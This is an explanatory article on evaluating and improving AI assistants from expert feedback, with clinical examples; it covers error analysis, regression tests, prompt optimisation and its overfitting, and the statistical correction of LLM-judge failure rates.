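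Some training methods keep more of this information. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, developed one for data in which several people compare the same two answers. It estimates the better answer and each rater's reliability together, by repeating two steps:

1. Estimate which answer is probably better, or whether they tie, giving more weight to raters who have been reliable so far.
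2. Use those estimates to recalculate how often each rater chooses correctly.

Once the estimates stop changing, the method discards the ties and trains the model on the remaining comparisons, giving more weight to those where reliable raters agreed. If five raters are equally reliable, a 3–2 vote counts about 58% as much as a 5–0 vote, whereas ordinary training gives both the same weight.

The researchers added this method to three existing training techniques and tested it with two small models and two datasets. Scores on automatic tests rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, though only 15 of the gains were statistically significant. With one common technique, a Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had badly hurt performance. In one case, the score rose from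 6.1% to 26.1%, but the model had scored 36.9% before any of this training.

Much of the benefit seems to come from recognising close calls. The share of comparisons treated as ties rose from about 12% to 29% in one dataset and 32% in the other. When the researchers kept the reliability estimates but removed the extra weight for agreement, most of the gain in the Llama example remained.

The method assumes that each comparison has one right answer. That is reasonable when raters disagree because of slips or carelessness, but risky when their professional standards differ, since the method may treat an expert with an unusual but defensible standard as unreliable. The third psychiatrist's ratings on boundaries could lose influence for that reason. The reliability estimates were also unstable for people who had rated very few items, as a busy expert might. One of the two datasets did not identify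 its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys methods that model systematic differences between raters or groups of raters. To be able to use these methods later, a developer needs to store each expert's rating separately, along with the expert's reason and professional background. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and sending the kinds of conversation they disagree about most to a person once the system is in use. A small team can do both without training a model. A team with only two experts has few other options, because their ratings alone can't show which expert is more reliable.

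## How do comments become changes to prompts and systems?

To turn experts' comments into changes, developers group them by type of failure, count each type and find where in the system it starts. Editing the prompt fixes some failures, but others require changes to the data, the software or the user interface.

### From notes to counted categories

*Error analysis* means reading a sample of conversations, noting what went wrong in plain words, grouping the notes and counting the groups. Husain and Shankar consider it the most important part of evaluating an AI product, and they take its two main steps from qualitative research. In *open coding*, the expert writes free notes on each conversation, without a list of categories. In *axial coding*, the expert or the developer groups similar notes into named failure categories.

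Suppose a hospital pharmacist reads 40 randomly chosen conversations in which ward staff asked an AI assistant about patients' records. She fails nine of them and writes ten comments. The right-hand column shows the categories she settles on afterwards:

| Comment | Failure category |
|---|---|
| "Potassium is Monday's. This morning's was 2.9." | Old or undated test result |
| "No date on the kidney test, can't tell if it's current." | Old or undated test result |
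| "Says haemoglobin is stable, misses today's drop." | Old or undated test result |
| "Dose too high because it used last month's kidney test." | Old or undated test result |
| "Adult dose for a six-year-old." | Dose not adjusted to the patient |
| "She weighs 41 kg. Too much." | Dose not adjusted to the patient |
| "Fine for most people, not with his liver." | Dose not adjusted to the patient |
| "Two insulins on the chart. It guessed which one." | Guessed instead of asking |
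| "Should have asked if he'd had the morning dose." | Guessed instead of asking |
| "Right, but three paragraphs for a yes or no." | None yet |

The fourth comment is about a dose that the assistant calculated correctly, but from an old test result. The pharmacist therefore groups it with the other comments about old results, though someone sorting by topic would have put it with the dosing errors. One repair might then fix all four.

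Old results affected 4 of the 40 conversations (10%), unadjusted doses affected 3 (7.5%) and guesses affected 2 (5%). The comment about length stays on its own until she finds others like it. With so few conversations, the order of the categories could easily change in the next sample. The counts also don't measure severity, so the team might reasonably start with the unadjusted doses, because an adult dose could kill a child.

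The pharmacist then reads more conversations, adding and changing categories as she goes. She might split the dosing category if the assistant turned out to ignore weight for one reason and liver disease for another. She can stop when new conversations no longer lead her to add or change a category, a point Husain and Shankar call *theoretical saturation*. Her list may still be missing rare failures.

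### What a language model can do with the comments

A person can sort ten comments in a few minutes, but a hospital pilot may produce hundreds. Between July and September 2025, 26 clinicians at Stanford tried an AI tool that summarised inpatients' charts, and generated 783 summaries. The team asked for feedback on all of them and received ratings for 172 (22%) and comments on 124 (16%).

The team used a language model to sort the comments. The model first split them into 331 separate remarks, since a clinician might praise the citations and criticise the dates in the same comment. The team had defined three broad groups, for remarks about overall usefulness, particular tasks and particular features. The model created 44 narrower labels within these groups and judged whether each remark was positive or negative. Physicians reviewed the model's work over several rounds while the team improved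 its instructions.

Clinicians rated 107 of the 172 summaries helpful and free of errors. They marked 31 of the other 65 "inaccurate/omitted information", but a developer can't tell from that label what to fix. The comments were more specific. Of 26 remarks about laboratory results, 21 were negative, as were all 6 about date stamps. Clinicians liked the citations better, with 7 positive remarks out of 11.

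The team did not report how often the model's labels matched a physician's, or how many clinicians made the 21 complaints about laboratory results. The number of clinicians matters because a few people can write a large share of the comments. In Dai and colleagues' study of AI scribes, 415 of 470 physicians left no comments, while one sleep specialist left so many that the software created a group for comments about sleep medicine. Those comments showed that the scribe made mistakes in sleep medicine, but not that it did worse there than elsewhere. Developers should therefore count how many people commented in each category, as well as how many comments they left.

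Software can also discard useful comments. When Dai and colleagues first used software to group their comments, it treated 148 of 467 as noise, although they clearly contained safety concerns. An important part of their final method was filtering out irrelevant comments before grouping the rest.

hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) suggests how to divide the work. Once a person has read and annotated 30 to 50 traces, a model can propose a first grouping, match later notes to the agreed categories and suggest changes to the prompt. It can also look for patterns, such as complaints about slowness tripling at busy times. People should still do the first reading, approve the categories, check the labels used for testing and work out the causes of failures.

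The guide's reason is that models tend to blur distinctions that matter for repairs. A model might file repeated complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", which would hide how many users find the product slow. It might also combine "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", which need different fixes. With the pharmacist's comments, a model could likewise file the dose based on an old kidney test under "dosing problems". The guide gives no measurements of how often models do this.

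### One complaint, several possible repairs

*Triage* means deciding what kind of repair each failure needs and how urgent it is. The complaint "Potassium is Monday's" could have at least five causes:

| What the developer finds in the trace | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model received both results and quoted the older one | Prompt edit: use the latest result and give its date |
| Today's result is in a laboratory system the assistant can't search | Missing document: connect that system |
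| The search tool returned only the ten oldest results | Tool repair: return the newest first |
| The answer was correct at 7 a.m., but the nurse read it at noon | Interface change: show when the assistant last checked |
| Today's result is provisional, and the hospital has no rule about quoting those | Policy decision by the laboratory and senior clinicians |

Only the first is a fault in the prompt, but a developer may be tempted to edit the prompt every time because it is the easiest thing to change. If the tool never returned today's result, telling the model to use the latest one won't help, and it could make matters worse because the model might then describe Monday's figure as the latest.

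To find the cause, the developer looks in the trace for the first step that went wrong. The AI scribe Hyperscribe makes this easier by working in four logged stages. It turns the audio into a transcript, the transcript into instructions, the instructions into structured details, and those details into entries in the patient's chart. If a diagnosis in the chart is wrong, engineers can see which stage introduced the error and repair only that stage.

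Shah and colleagues sorted the 107 comments on Hyperscribe into themes. The largest, with 42 comments, covered failures to produce the right chart entries, such as a treatment plan only one sentence long. In response, the engineers changed how the software detected instructions, tightened the prompts and let users customise the output. Another 22 comments were about the controls and workflow. One clinician complained that she had to resume a paused recording before she could stop it. The team redesigned the buttons, because changing the prompt couldn't have fixed this problem. They would not have found it by scoring finished notes.

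Many investigations ended without an engineering fix. The researchers list 19 outcomes, of which 6 were improvements to the system. In 7 cases, the team explained to customers how the product worked, usually because the customers had expected something it wasn't designed to do. Another 4 led to customised settings and 2 to requests for new features.

Repairs based on comments may also have little effect on an overall score. The Hyperscribe team's median score on its 823 test cases stayed between 83% and 84% while the team wrote new prompts, restructured data and changed how it detected instructions. The score rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer language models. Complaints about brief plans almost disappeared after the release that included the repairs. The newer models may have contributed to that drop, but repairing a fault in a few notes can also help the clinicians affected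 without moving the median.

### Turning a fixed failure into a permanent test

A repaired fault can return when someone edits the prompt for another reason or switches to a new model. To catch this, developers use *regression tests*, saved cases that they rerun after every change to check that the system still handles them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The system should pass nearly all its regression tests, so a drop in the score means something has broken. Stanford's ChatEHR team similarly adds clinicians' verdicts to its test cases.

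For the complaint about potassium, the developer could save:

1. A copy of the patient's record without identifying details, containing Monday's result of 3.9 and today's 2.9.
2. The question "What's her potassium?"
3. A pass condition confirmed by the pharmacist: the answer gives 2.9 and today's date.
4. A companion question, "What was it on Monday?", for which the right answer is 3.9.

The companion question tests whether the fix has gone too far. Anthropic's team faced this risk when testing web search in its chatbot, Claude. If every test question had needed a search, a model that searched for everything would have passed, so the team added questions that Claude should answer from what it already knew, such as who founded Apple.

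Anthropic advises making each task clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so "Tells the nurse to contact the doctor" is a better pass condition than "Gives a suitable warning". A program can check simple conditions, such as a number or a date, but other conditions need an expert or an LLM judge.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the developer has to run each test repeatedly. An assistant that still gets the potassium question wrong one time in five has a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row and an 11% chance of passing ten.

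Regression tests cover only known failures, so the developer also needs held-out cases. The developer should check which answers changed as well as the total score. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models and compared the models' answers before and after. On a legal task about hearsay evidence, one revised prompt corrected 8 answers and broke 9 others. Accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points, but 17 of the 49 outcomes had changed.

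Some revisions did much better, including one that corrected 12 answers and broke 2 on a test of following instructions. A hospital would still want an expert to read the two new failures before releasing the prompt, in case one was dangerous.

### Letting software rewrite the prompt

Mitra and Mahmud's experiment is an example of *automatic prompt optimisation*, in which software repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tests the results. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed a method that uses written feedback as well as scores:

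1. Run the current prompt on a few training cases and keep the traces.
2. Score each output and attach written feedback, such as which requirement it failed.
3. Have a language model read the prompt, traces and feedback, then rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the same cases with the new prompt and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Score the surviving prompts on a separate set of validation cases.
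6. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation case, then repeat.

A search that revises only the prompt with the highest average score can get stuck, because another prompt may contain an idea that helps with only a few cases. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. The gains varied by task. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69 on questions that required combining several documents, but only from 47.8 to 52.7 on following detailed instructions.

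These experiments used automatic feedback. Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA can also use written explanations from people, which would let a pharmacist's comments guide the rewriting. But every new prompt produces new answers that need scores. For Qwen3 8B, the search used between 1,839 and 7,051 scored runs per task. An expert who spent three minutes on each run would need 92 to 353 hours per task, so a program or an LLM judge has to do most of the scoring.

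Detailed feedback can produce much better prompts than a single score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied GEPA to an AI system that researches questions and writes reports with citations. In one version, LLM judges gave separate feedback on aspects such as whether a source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The resulting prompts improved reports on new topics. When the researchers reduced the feedback to a single score, the resulting prompts produced worse reports on new topics than the original prompt did. They ran each version only twice, but the result supports collecting comments as well as ratings.

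### Prompts that fit only a few cases

A prompt *overfits* when it improves results on the cases it was written to fix but not on new ones. After reading the pharmacist's comments, a developer might add "Never give a six-year-old an adult dose." That fixes the conversation she complained about but doesn't cover five-year-olds. "Check the patient's age and weight before giving a dose" covers children of both ages and the 41 kg woman.

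Automatic optimisers can write overly specific rules too. Lumer and colleagues gave one optimiser, GEPA, 24 tasks for training and 24 for validation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompt raised the validation score by 0.20, but it raised the score on 500 tasks about new topics by only 0.079. Nearly half the words in that prompt were memorised answers to training questions, and these answers didn't improve the score even on the questions they came from.

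The researchers attribute the gap between the two gains to chance in selecting the best prompt. When software tries several prompts on 24 cases with imperfect scoring, the top score is partly due to luck. When the researchers wrote out the useful rules by hand, they got most of the improvement on new topics. A developer can therefore read an optimised prompt, keep the general rules and delete the rest.

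Optimisation can also make a prompt worse. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) used a reimplementation of GEPA to optimise prompts on 30 arithmetic problems. The model then solved an average of 34.0% of the test problems with the optimised prompts, compared with 62.4% with the original. A developer who compared only the optimised prompts with one another would have missed this drop. On a set of logic puzzles, optimisation did not change the average score. The tests used a small model and only 50 problems per benchmark, and the original GEPA software might have done better.

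Better results on the cases used to revise a prompt are weak evidence that the final prompt is better. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine methods of choosing what evidence to give the model that rewrites the prompt. The method that most reliably improved results on the cases used for revision raised test scores by only 1.4 points on average.

A prompt that keeps getting longer is another warning sign. *TextReg* (2026) links overfitting to longer prompts that accumulate narrow instructions. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), prompts generally kept growing after their scores levelled off. The developer should keep the version that scores best on separate validation cases, which may not be the latest, and then test it once on held-out cases.

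An optimised prompt may also improve for reasons unrelated to the feedback. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave optimisers wrong answers to learn from. On science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, they found that this did not lead to significantly worse results than using the right answers. They think the optimisers mostly added general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not concluding "unknown", and rarely learned anything from a particular question.

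A developer could check whether the content of the experts' comments improved the prompt by running the optimiser again with the comments attached to the wrong conversations. If both prompts do equally well on held-out cases, the content probably made little difference.

### Expert approval and conflicting instructions

An optimiser may propose a change that doesn't match what an expert meant by a comment, so the expert should see the change. In *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a web tool that shows experts these proposed changes. The experts use it to have a language model label text according to their own written definitions, for example to label how intimate a person's message to an AI companion is.

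The expert reads the model's labels and comments on mistakes in ordinary language. CALICO summarises the comments into reusable guidance, such as when to use one label rather than another. It then shows the expert a revised prompt with the changes marked, and saves it as a new version only if she approves.

The same method would suit the pharmacist. If the software proposed "Check age, weight and kidney function before giving a dose", she could point out that it had left out liver function, even if she didn't know how to write prompts.

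Yuan and colleagues did not measure how well this use of comments works or run a user study. They did test an optimiser that learns from examples an expert has labelled. It raised agreement with one expert by 13.0 percentage points on average and with another by 7.4.

Those two experts often disagreed with each other, and gave the same intimacy label to only 34.8% of messages. The researchers tuned one prompt on each expert's labels and tested both prompts on 35 messages:

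| Prompt tuned on | Agreement with expert A | Agreement with expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Expert B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

A prompt tuned to one expert's standard therefore matched the other's poorly. If a developer combined both experts' comments, the prompt could contain contradictory rules, and nobody could predict which one the model would follow. The expert with the final say needs to choose between those rules before the developer edits the prompt.

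Developers don't always need a single rule for personal preferences. Some clinicians complained that Hyperscribe's notes were almost word-for-word transcripts, while others found them too compressed. The right level of detail depended on the specialty, the type of note and the clinician's own style, so the team let users supply guidance and examples of what they wanted. A hospital could similarly let users choose the length of an answer, but not the maximum dose of a drug.

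Contradictions can also build up when only one expert comments. She may ask the assistant in March to explain its reasoning and in June to keep answers to two sentences. Before adding a rule, the developer should look for an existing one on the same subject and rewrite it if necessary. This is easier if the developer has recorded which comment and test case led to each rule. The developer can then also try removing old rules and drop any the system no longer needs to pass its tests.

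### Could a model have found the faults alone?

If optimisers often gain little from the content of feedback, a language model may be able to do without it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by having models revise faulty answers with and without feedback.

The researchers began with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, including software, maths and logic problems. Another model created 2,000 faulty answers by planting four kinds of error: it reversed cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users would delete all users. The model that planted the errors also wrote short, casual feedback explaining how to fix each answer.

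A larger and a smaller model then revised every answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. A third model judged whether each revision had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations:

| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
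| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

For the smaller model on planted errors, the paper elsewhere gives 42.7% and 77.9%, a slightly larger gain.

The larger model could therefore fix most of the errors alone. It needed feedback to fix 205 of the 2,000 planted errors (10%) and 215 of the 1,000 real ones (22%). Less detailed feedback also helped. On a smaller sample of planted errors, the larger model fixed 92.8% when the feedback described the problem but not the solution, and 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong. This minimal feedback gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation.

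Every planted case contained an error, and the researchers told the model to improve the answer, so these results don't show that a model can find faults in live conversations. There, wrong answers aren't marked in advance, and a model that revises every answer might damage good ones, a risk the study did not measure.

The figures for real complaints are also less reliable. People who checked the third model's verdicts agreed with them much more on planted errors (kappa 0.81) than on real complaints (kappa 0.24). A real complaint counted as "fixed" if the revision did what the user asked, whether or not the user was right.

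The feedback came from ordinary users or a model, and experts might add more. A model can detect a reversed condition by reading the code, but it can't infer from an answer alone that today's potassium result is in another system.

A developer can use the same comparison during triage by asking a strong model to revise a failed answer before giving it the expert's comment. If the model fixes the fault, an automatic second check might catch similar mistakes before users see them. If it doesn't, the comment probably contains knowledge that the system lacks, and the developer should add that knowledge to the prompt or the documents the assistant searches.

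The researchers also asked an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions. They looked at cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, so the judge should always have preferred it. For the larger model, the judge preferred it in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of those with real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think improvements in style often swayed the judge. A developer who relied on it could have rejected many of the repairs that feedback made possible.

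## Can an automated judge apply the expert's standard to the rest?

An LLM judge can apply an expert's standard to thousands of conversations she will never read, if the question is narrow and someone has compared the judge's verdicts with hers. Even then, the judge's raw count of failures is usually wrong, but a developer can correct the count. Judges do much worse on broad qualities, and may completely miss problems such as bias against a group of patients.

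### One judge for one failure

The hospital pharmacist in the earlier example found two conversations in which the assistant had guessed instead of asking. In one, the patient's chart listed two insulins and the assistant picked one. The developer could build a judge that checks only for this kind of guessing, to find out how often it happens in 20,000 conversations a week.

hamel.dev advises checking first whether ordinary code can do the job. A program can tell whether an answer includes the date of a test result, and the developer doesn't need expert labels to validate it. Deciding whether a nurse's question was ambiguous takes judgement, so the developer needs a language model and these steps:

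1. The pharmacist labels 100 to 200 conversations as pass or fail for this failure only, with a short comment on each.
2. The developer sets aside 10–20% of them as examples for the judge's prompt. The rest are split equally between a development set and a held-out set.
3. The developer writes the prompt from the pharmacist's comments, for example: "Fail the answer if the chart allows more than one reading of the question and the assistant chose one without asking."
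4. The developer runs the judge on the development set, reads the disagreements with the pharmacist, revises the prompt and repeats.
5. The developer runs the finished judge once on the held-out set. If the result is poor and leads to more changes, the next test needs new conversations.

A disagreement can have causes other than the prompt. The judge may not have received the patient's medication list, or the pharmacist may have mislabelled the conversation. The guide recommends giving the judge only the parts of the trace it needs, since extra material can distract it. The guide also warns against asking one judge to catch many kinds of error, because the judge's mistakes are then harder to diagnose.

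At three minutes each, 200 labels would take 10 hours, or five weeks for an expert with two hours a week. Finding enough failures could take much longer. The guide suggests at least 30 in the development set and another 30 in the held-out set. If the assistant guesses in 5% of conversations, the pharmacist would have to read about 1,200 random ones to find 60. Searching for conversations similar to known failures is faster, but the labelled set will then overrepresent failures. A judge is therefore worth building only for a failure that matters and persists after the developer has tried to fix it.

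### Criteria that change during grading

These steps assume that the pharmacist knows what she wants before she starts labelling. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often don't. It describes EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

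Nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to judge lists of well-known people and organisations that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. Several participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

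Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of their criteria by grading. One participant said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave some bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier ones, so the tool was learning from grades he no longer agreed with.

The participants were developers working briefly on an unfamiliar task, so a pharmacist with 20 years' experience may change her mind less than they did. But she has probably never had to decide how often an AI assistant should ask a question before answering. The developer should let her revise the criterion while she works on the development set. Once she stops changing it, she should regrade the held-out set without seeing the judge's verdicts. Otherwise, the final test will count the judge as wrong where it departs from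 a standard she has abandoned.

In a separate test on a system that wrote product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. On a medical system, they caught only 33% of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones. The researchers gave EvalGen only 16 graded outputs for each system.

### A judge with two memories

If an expert's standard keeps changing, rebuilding the judge each time is slow. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a method that updates a judge from written comments without retraining the model. It keeps two kinds of memory:

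- *Semantic memory* contains general rules. From a comment on one database query, the system might extract the rule that queries should always use the company's approved tables.
- *Episodic memory* contains specific cases, especially ones the judge got wrong.

To judge a new output, the system gives the model all the rules and the most similar past cases. In the hospital example, the rule might be to ask when the chart can be read two ways, and one stored case would be the patient with two insulins. If the pharmacist changes her mind, the developer can delete or replace the old entries.

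Databricks compared MemAlign with three automatic prompt optimisers, including GEPA. With up to 50 examples, adapting a judge took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03 on average, compared with 9 to 85 minutes and $1 to $5 for the optimisers. On new examples, MemAlign was better at judging whether answers were correct and about equally good on other criteria. Some judges improved after only two to ten examples. With five or fewer examples, written comments worked slightly better than labels alone, but the advantage shrank as more examples were added.

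MemAlign often scored above 90% on the examples it had learned from, but this is weak evidence of how well it would judge new conversations, because the judge can look up the old answers. The method also adds about a second to each judgement.

*Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code* (Nosov, Martinović and colleagues) describes a second test, which applied the method to Databricks' own coding assistant. The assistant writes notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Experts graded 50 notebooks on nine aspects, from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and explained their scores. The team repeatedly taught the automated judges with three-quarters of the notebooks and tested them on the rest.

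Errors fell significantly on three of the nine aspects. The table shows the average gap between the judge's score and the experts':

| Aspect | Original judge | With both memories | With general rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Using the trained model | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Handling missing data | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

Four other aspects started with gaps of 0.10 or less, so they had little room to improve. The gap for exploring the data grew by 0.13, which could have been chance. The experts disagreed with one another most on that aspect, so the judge had no consistent standard to learn.

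The specific cases mattered more than the team had expected. Without them, the judge did not improve on missing data, and its error on another aspect, recording experiments, rose from 0.06 to 0.40. A general rule can evidently cause mistakes when the judge has no examples of where it applies.

Databricks developed MemAlign, owns the assistant and measured the results in both tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. A small average gap can also hide failures the judge missed. If nearly all the notebooks had deserved a 3, a judge that gave every notebook a 3 would also have had a small average gap.

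### High agreement from a useless judge

The same problem arises with pass or fail ratings. Suppose an expert fails 10 of 200 conversations, and the developer compares two judges with her verdicts:

| | Failures caught | Good conversations failed | Agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that passes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 190 | 95% |
| Judge that looks for the failure | 8 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 89.5% |

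The useless judge agrees with the expert more often. Its kappa would be 0, but kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors are missed failures or false alarms. For that, the developer needs the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of failing conversations that it fails, and its *specificity*, the share of good ones that it passes. The second judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

High agreement can be hard to interpret in published results as well. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, learned a simple translation from a model's labels to a person's. In one medical task, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". Translating the labels raised agreement with the nurse from 5–11% to as much as 80%, and one or two examples per category produced much of the gain.

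This is an easy way to correct a judge that consistently uses a label differently from the expert. But a translation can also raise agreement by turning nearly every label into the expert's most common one. In the related task of rating how risky a question was, agreement rose from between 21% and 43% to about 85% for all three models, which is consistent with that explanation. Sensitivity and specificity for each label would show whether the judge's translated labels still identify the rarer, more serious cases.

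Which error matters more depends on what the judge is for. If 200 of 20,000 conversations contain a dangerous dose, the second judge above would catch 160 of them but also wrongly flag 1,980 others. An expert reading the flagged conversations would find a real failure in about one of every 13, compared with one in 100 if she read conversations at random. But 2,140 flagged conversations would still be far too many for her to read.

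### Correcting the judge's count

A judge's failure rate combines real failures with false alarms. If *f* is the true failure rate, then:

observed rate = *f* × sensitivity + (1 − *f*) × (1 − specificity)

Volunteered flags follow the same kind of equation, but the developer can't tell what share of failures users flagged. A judge, however, can rate conversations that an expert has already labelled, which allows the developer to estimate both its error rates. Rearranging the equation gives:

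true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge fails 18% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90:

(0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.70 = 0.114, or 11.4%

Of 1,000 conversations, about 114 are bad and 886 are good. The judge fails 91 of the bad ones and passes the other 23. It also wrongly fails 89 of the good ones, so nearly half of the 180 conversations it fails are good.

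Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low. The judge in this example overstates the failure rate when fewer than a third of conversations are bad and understates it when more are. A developer who fixes half the failures will therefore see the judge's count fall by much less than half.

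The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the expert's. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs. On EvalGen's medical test, J was only 0.23.

### How much a small held-out set can show

The 11.4% estimate is less precise than it looks, because a single verdict on the held-out set can change it by about 3 percentage points. Suppose the set had 40 failing conversations, of which the judge caught 32, and 40 good ones, of which it passed 36. If the judge had passed 35 of the good ones instead, the corrected failure rate would be 8.1%. If it had passed 37, the rate would be 14.5%.

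Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. In this example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to about 21%, even if the judge has rated 20,000 conversations. Rating another 20,000 would barely narrow the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 80 expert labels.

The developer might do better without the judge. If the expert had labelled 80 random conversations and counted the failures, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge improves on such a count. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% in the most favourable case, where half of the conversations fail. The same formula gives a threshold of about 92% when 11% fail.

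Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat the human count. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge that falls short may still be good for finding failures for the expert to read.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that makes better use of the labels by combining a small, trusted set with many machine predictions. The judge rates every conversation, and the developer uses a random sample of expert labels to estimate how far the judge's count is off.

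Suppose the judge fails 18% of 20,000 conversations. In a random sample of 200, it fails 34 (17%) and the expert fails 20 (10%). The judge overstates the rate by 7 percentage points in the sample, so the developer subtracts 7 from 18 and estimates that the expert would fail 11% of all the conversations.

If the judge is poor, subtracting its error can add more noise than its verdicts are worth. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

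estimate = expert's rate in sample + *λ* × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

When *λ* is 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and when *λ* is 1, it is the original method. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.44 in this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formulas needed to compare the methods:

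| Method, with 200 random expert labels | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's labels alone | 10.0% | 4.2 |
| Correction formula | 11.4% | 6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 11.0% | 4.5 |
| PPI++ | 10.4% | 3.5 |

PPI++ gives about the same precision as 290 expert labels would without a judge. That saves the expert four and a half hours of reading, which is useful but does not come close to replacing her.

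The two prediction-powered methods need a labelled sample that contains good and bad conversations in their usual proportions. In the set of 40 failures and 40 good conversations, the judge marked 36 (45%) as failures and the expert marked 40 (50%). Prediction-powered inference would therefore raise the judge's 18% estimate by 5 percentage points to 23%, about twice the true rate. The correction formula still works with such a set because it measures the judge's accuracy separately on good and bad conversations. A developer who searched for failures to build the held-out set should use the correction formula, and one who labelled a random sample should use PPI++.

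### When the assistant changes

The correction formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on new conversations as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this kind of assumption. The study used a language model to decide whether points in different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and corrected the results using a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. Those rates came from labelled pairs that all involved AI reviews, but the study also applied them to pairs of human reviews. It describes the assumption as plausible but untested.

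The risk is greatest when a developer replaces the model behind the assistant. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 11.4% to 13%, but the new model's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The judge now marks 16.5% of conversations as failures. The old correction still assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 and gives an estimated failure rate of 9.3%, so the assistant seems to have improved when it has become worse.

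Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when he used LLM judges to compare two models' answers to biology and mathematics exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for the first model's answers and only 0.18 for the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models could lead someone to conclude confidently that the worse model was better.

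Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. A difference that could be chance doesn't prove the error rates are the same, particularly with a small labelled set. When the model changes, the expert therefore needs to label some of the new model's answers before the developer compares failure rates.

### How judges compare with clinicians

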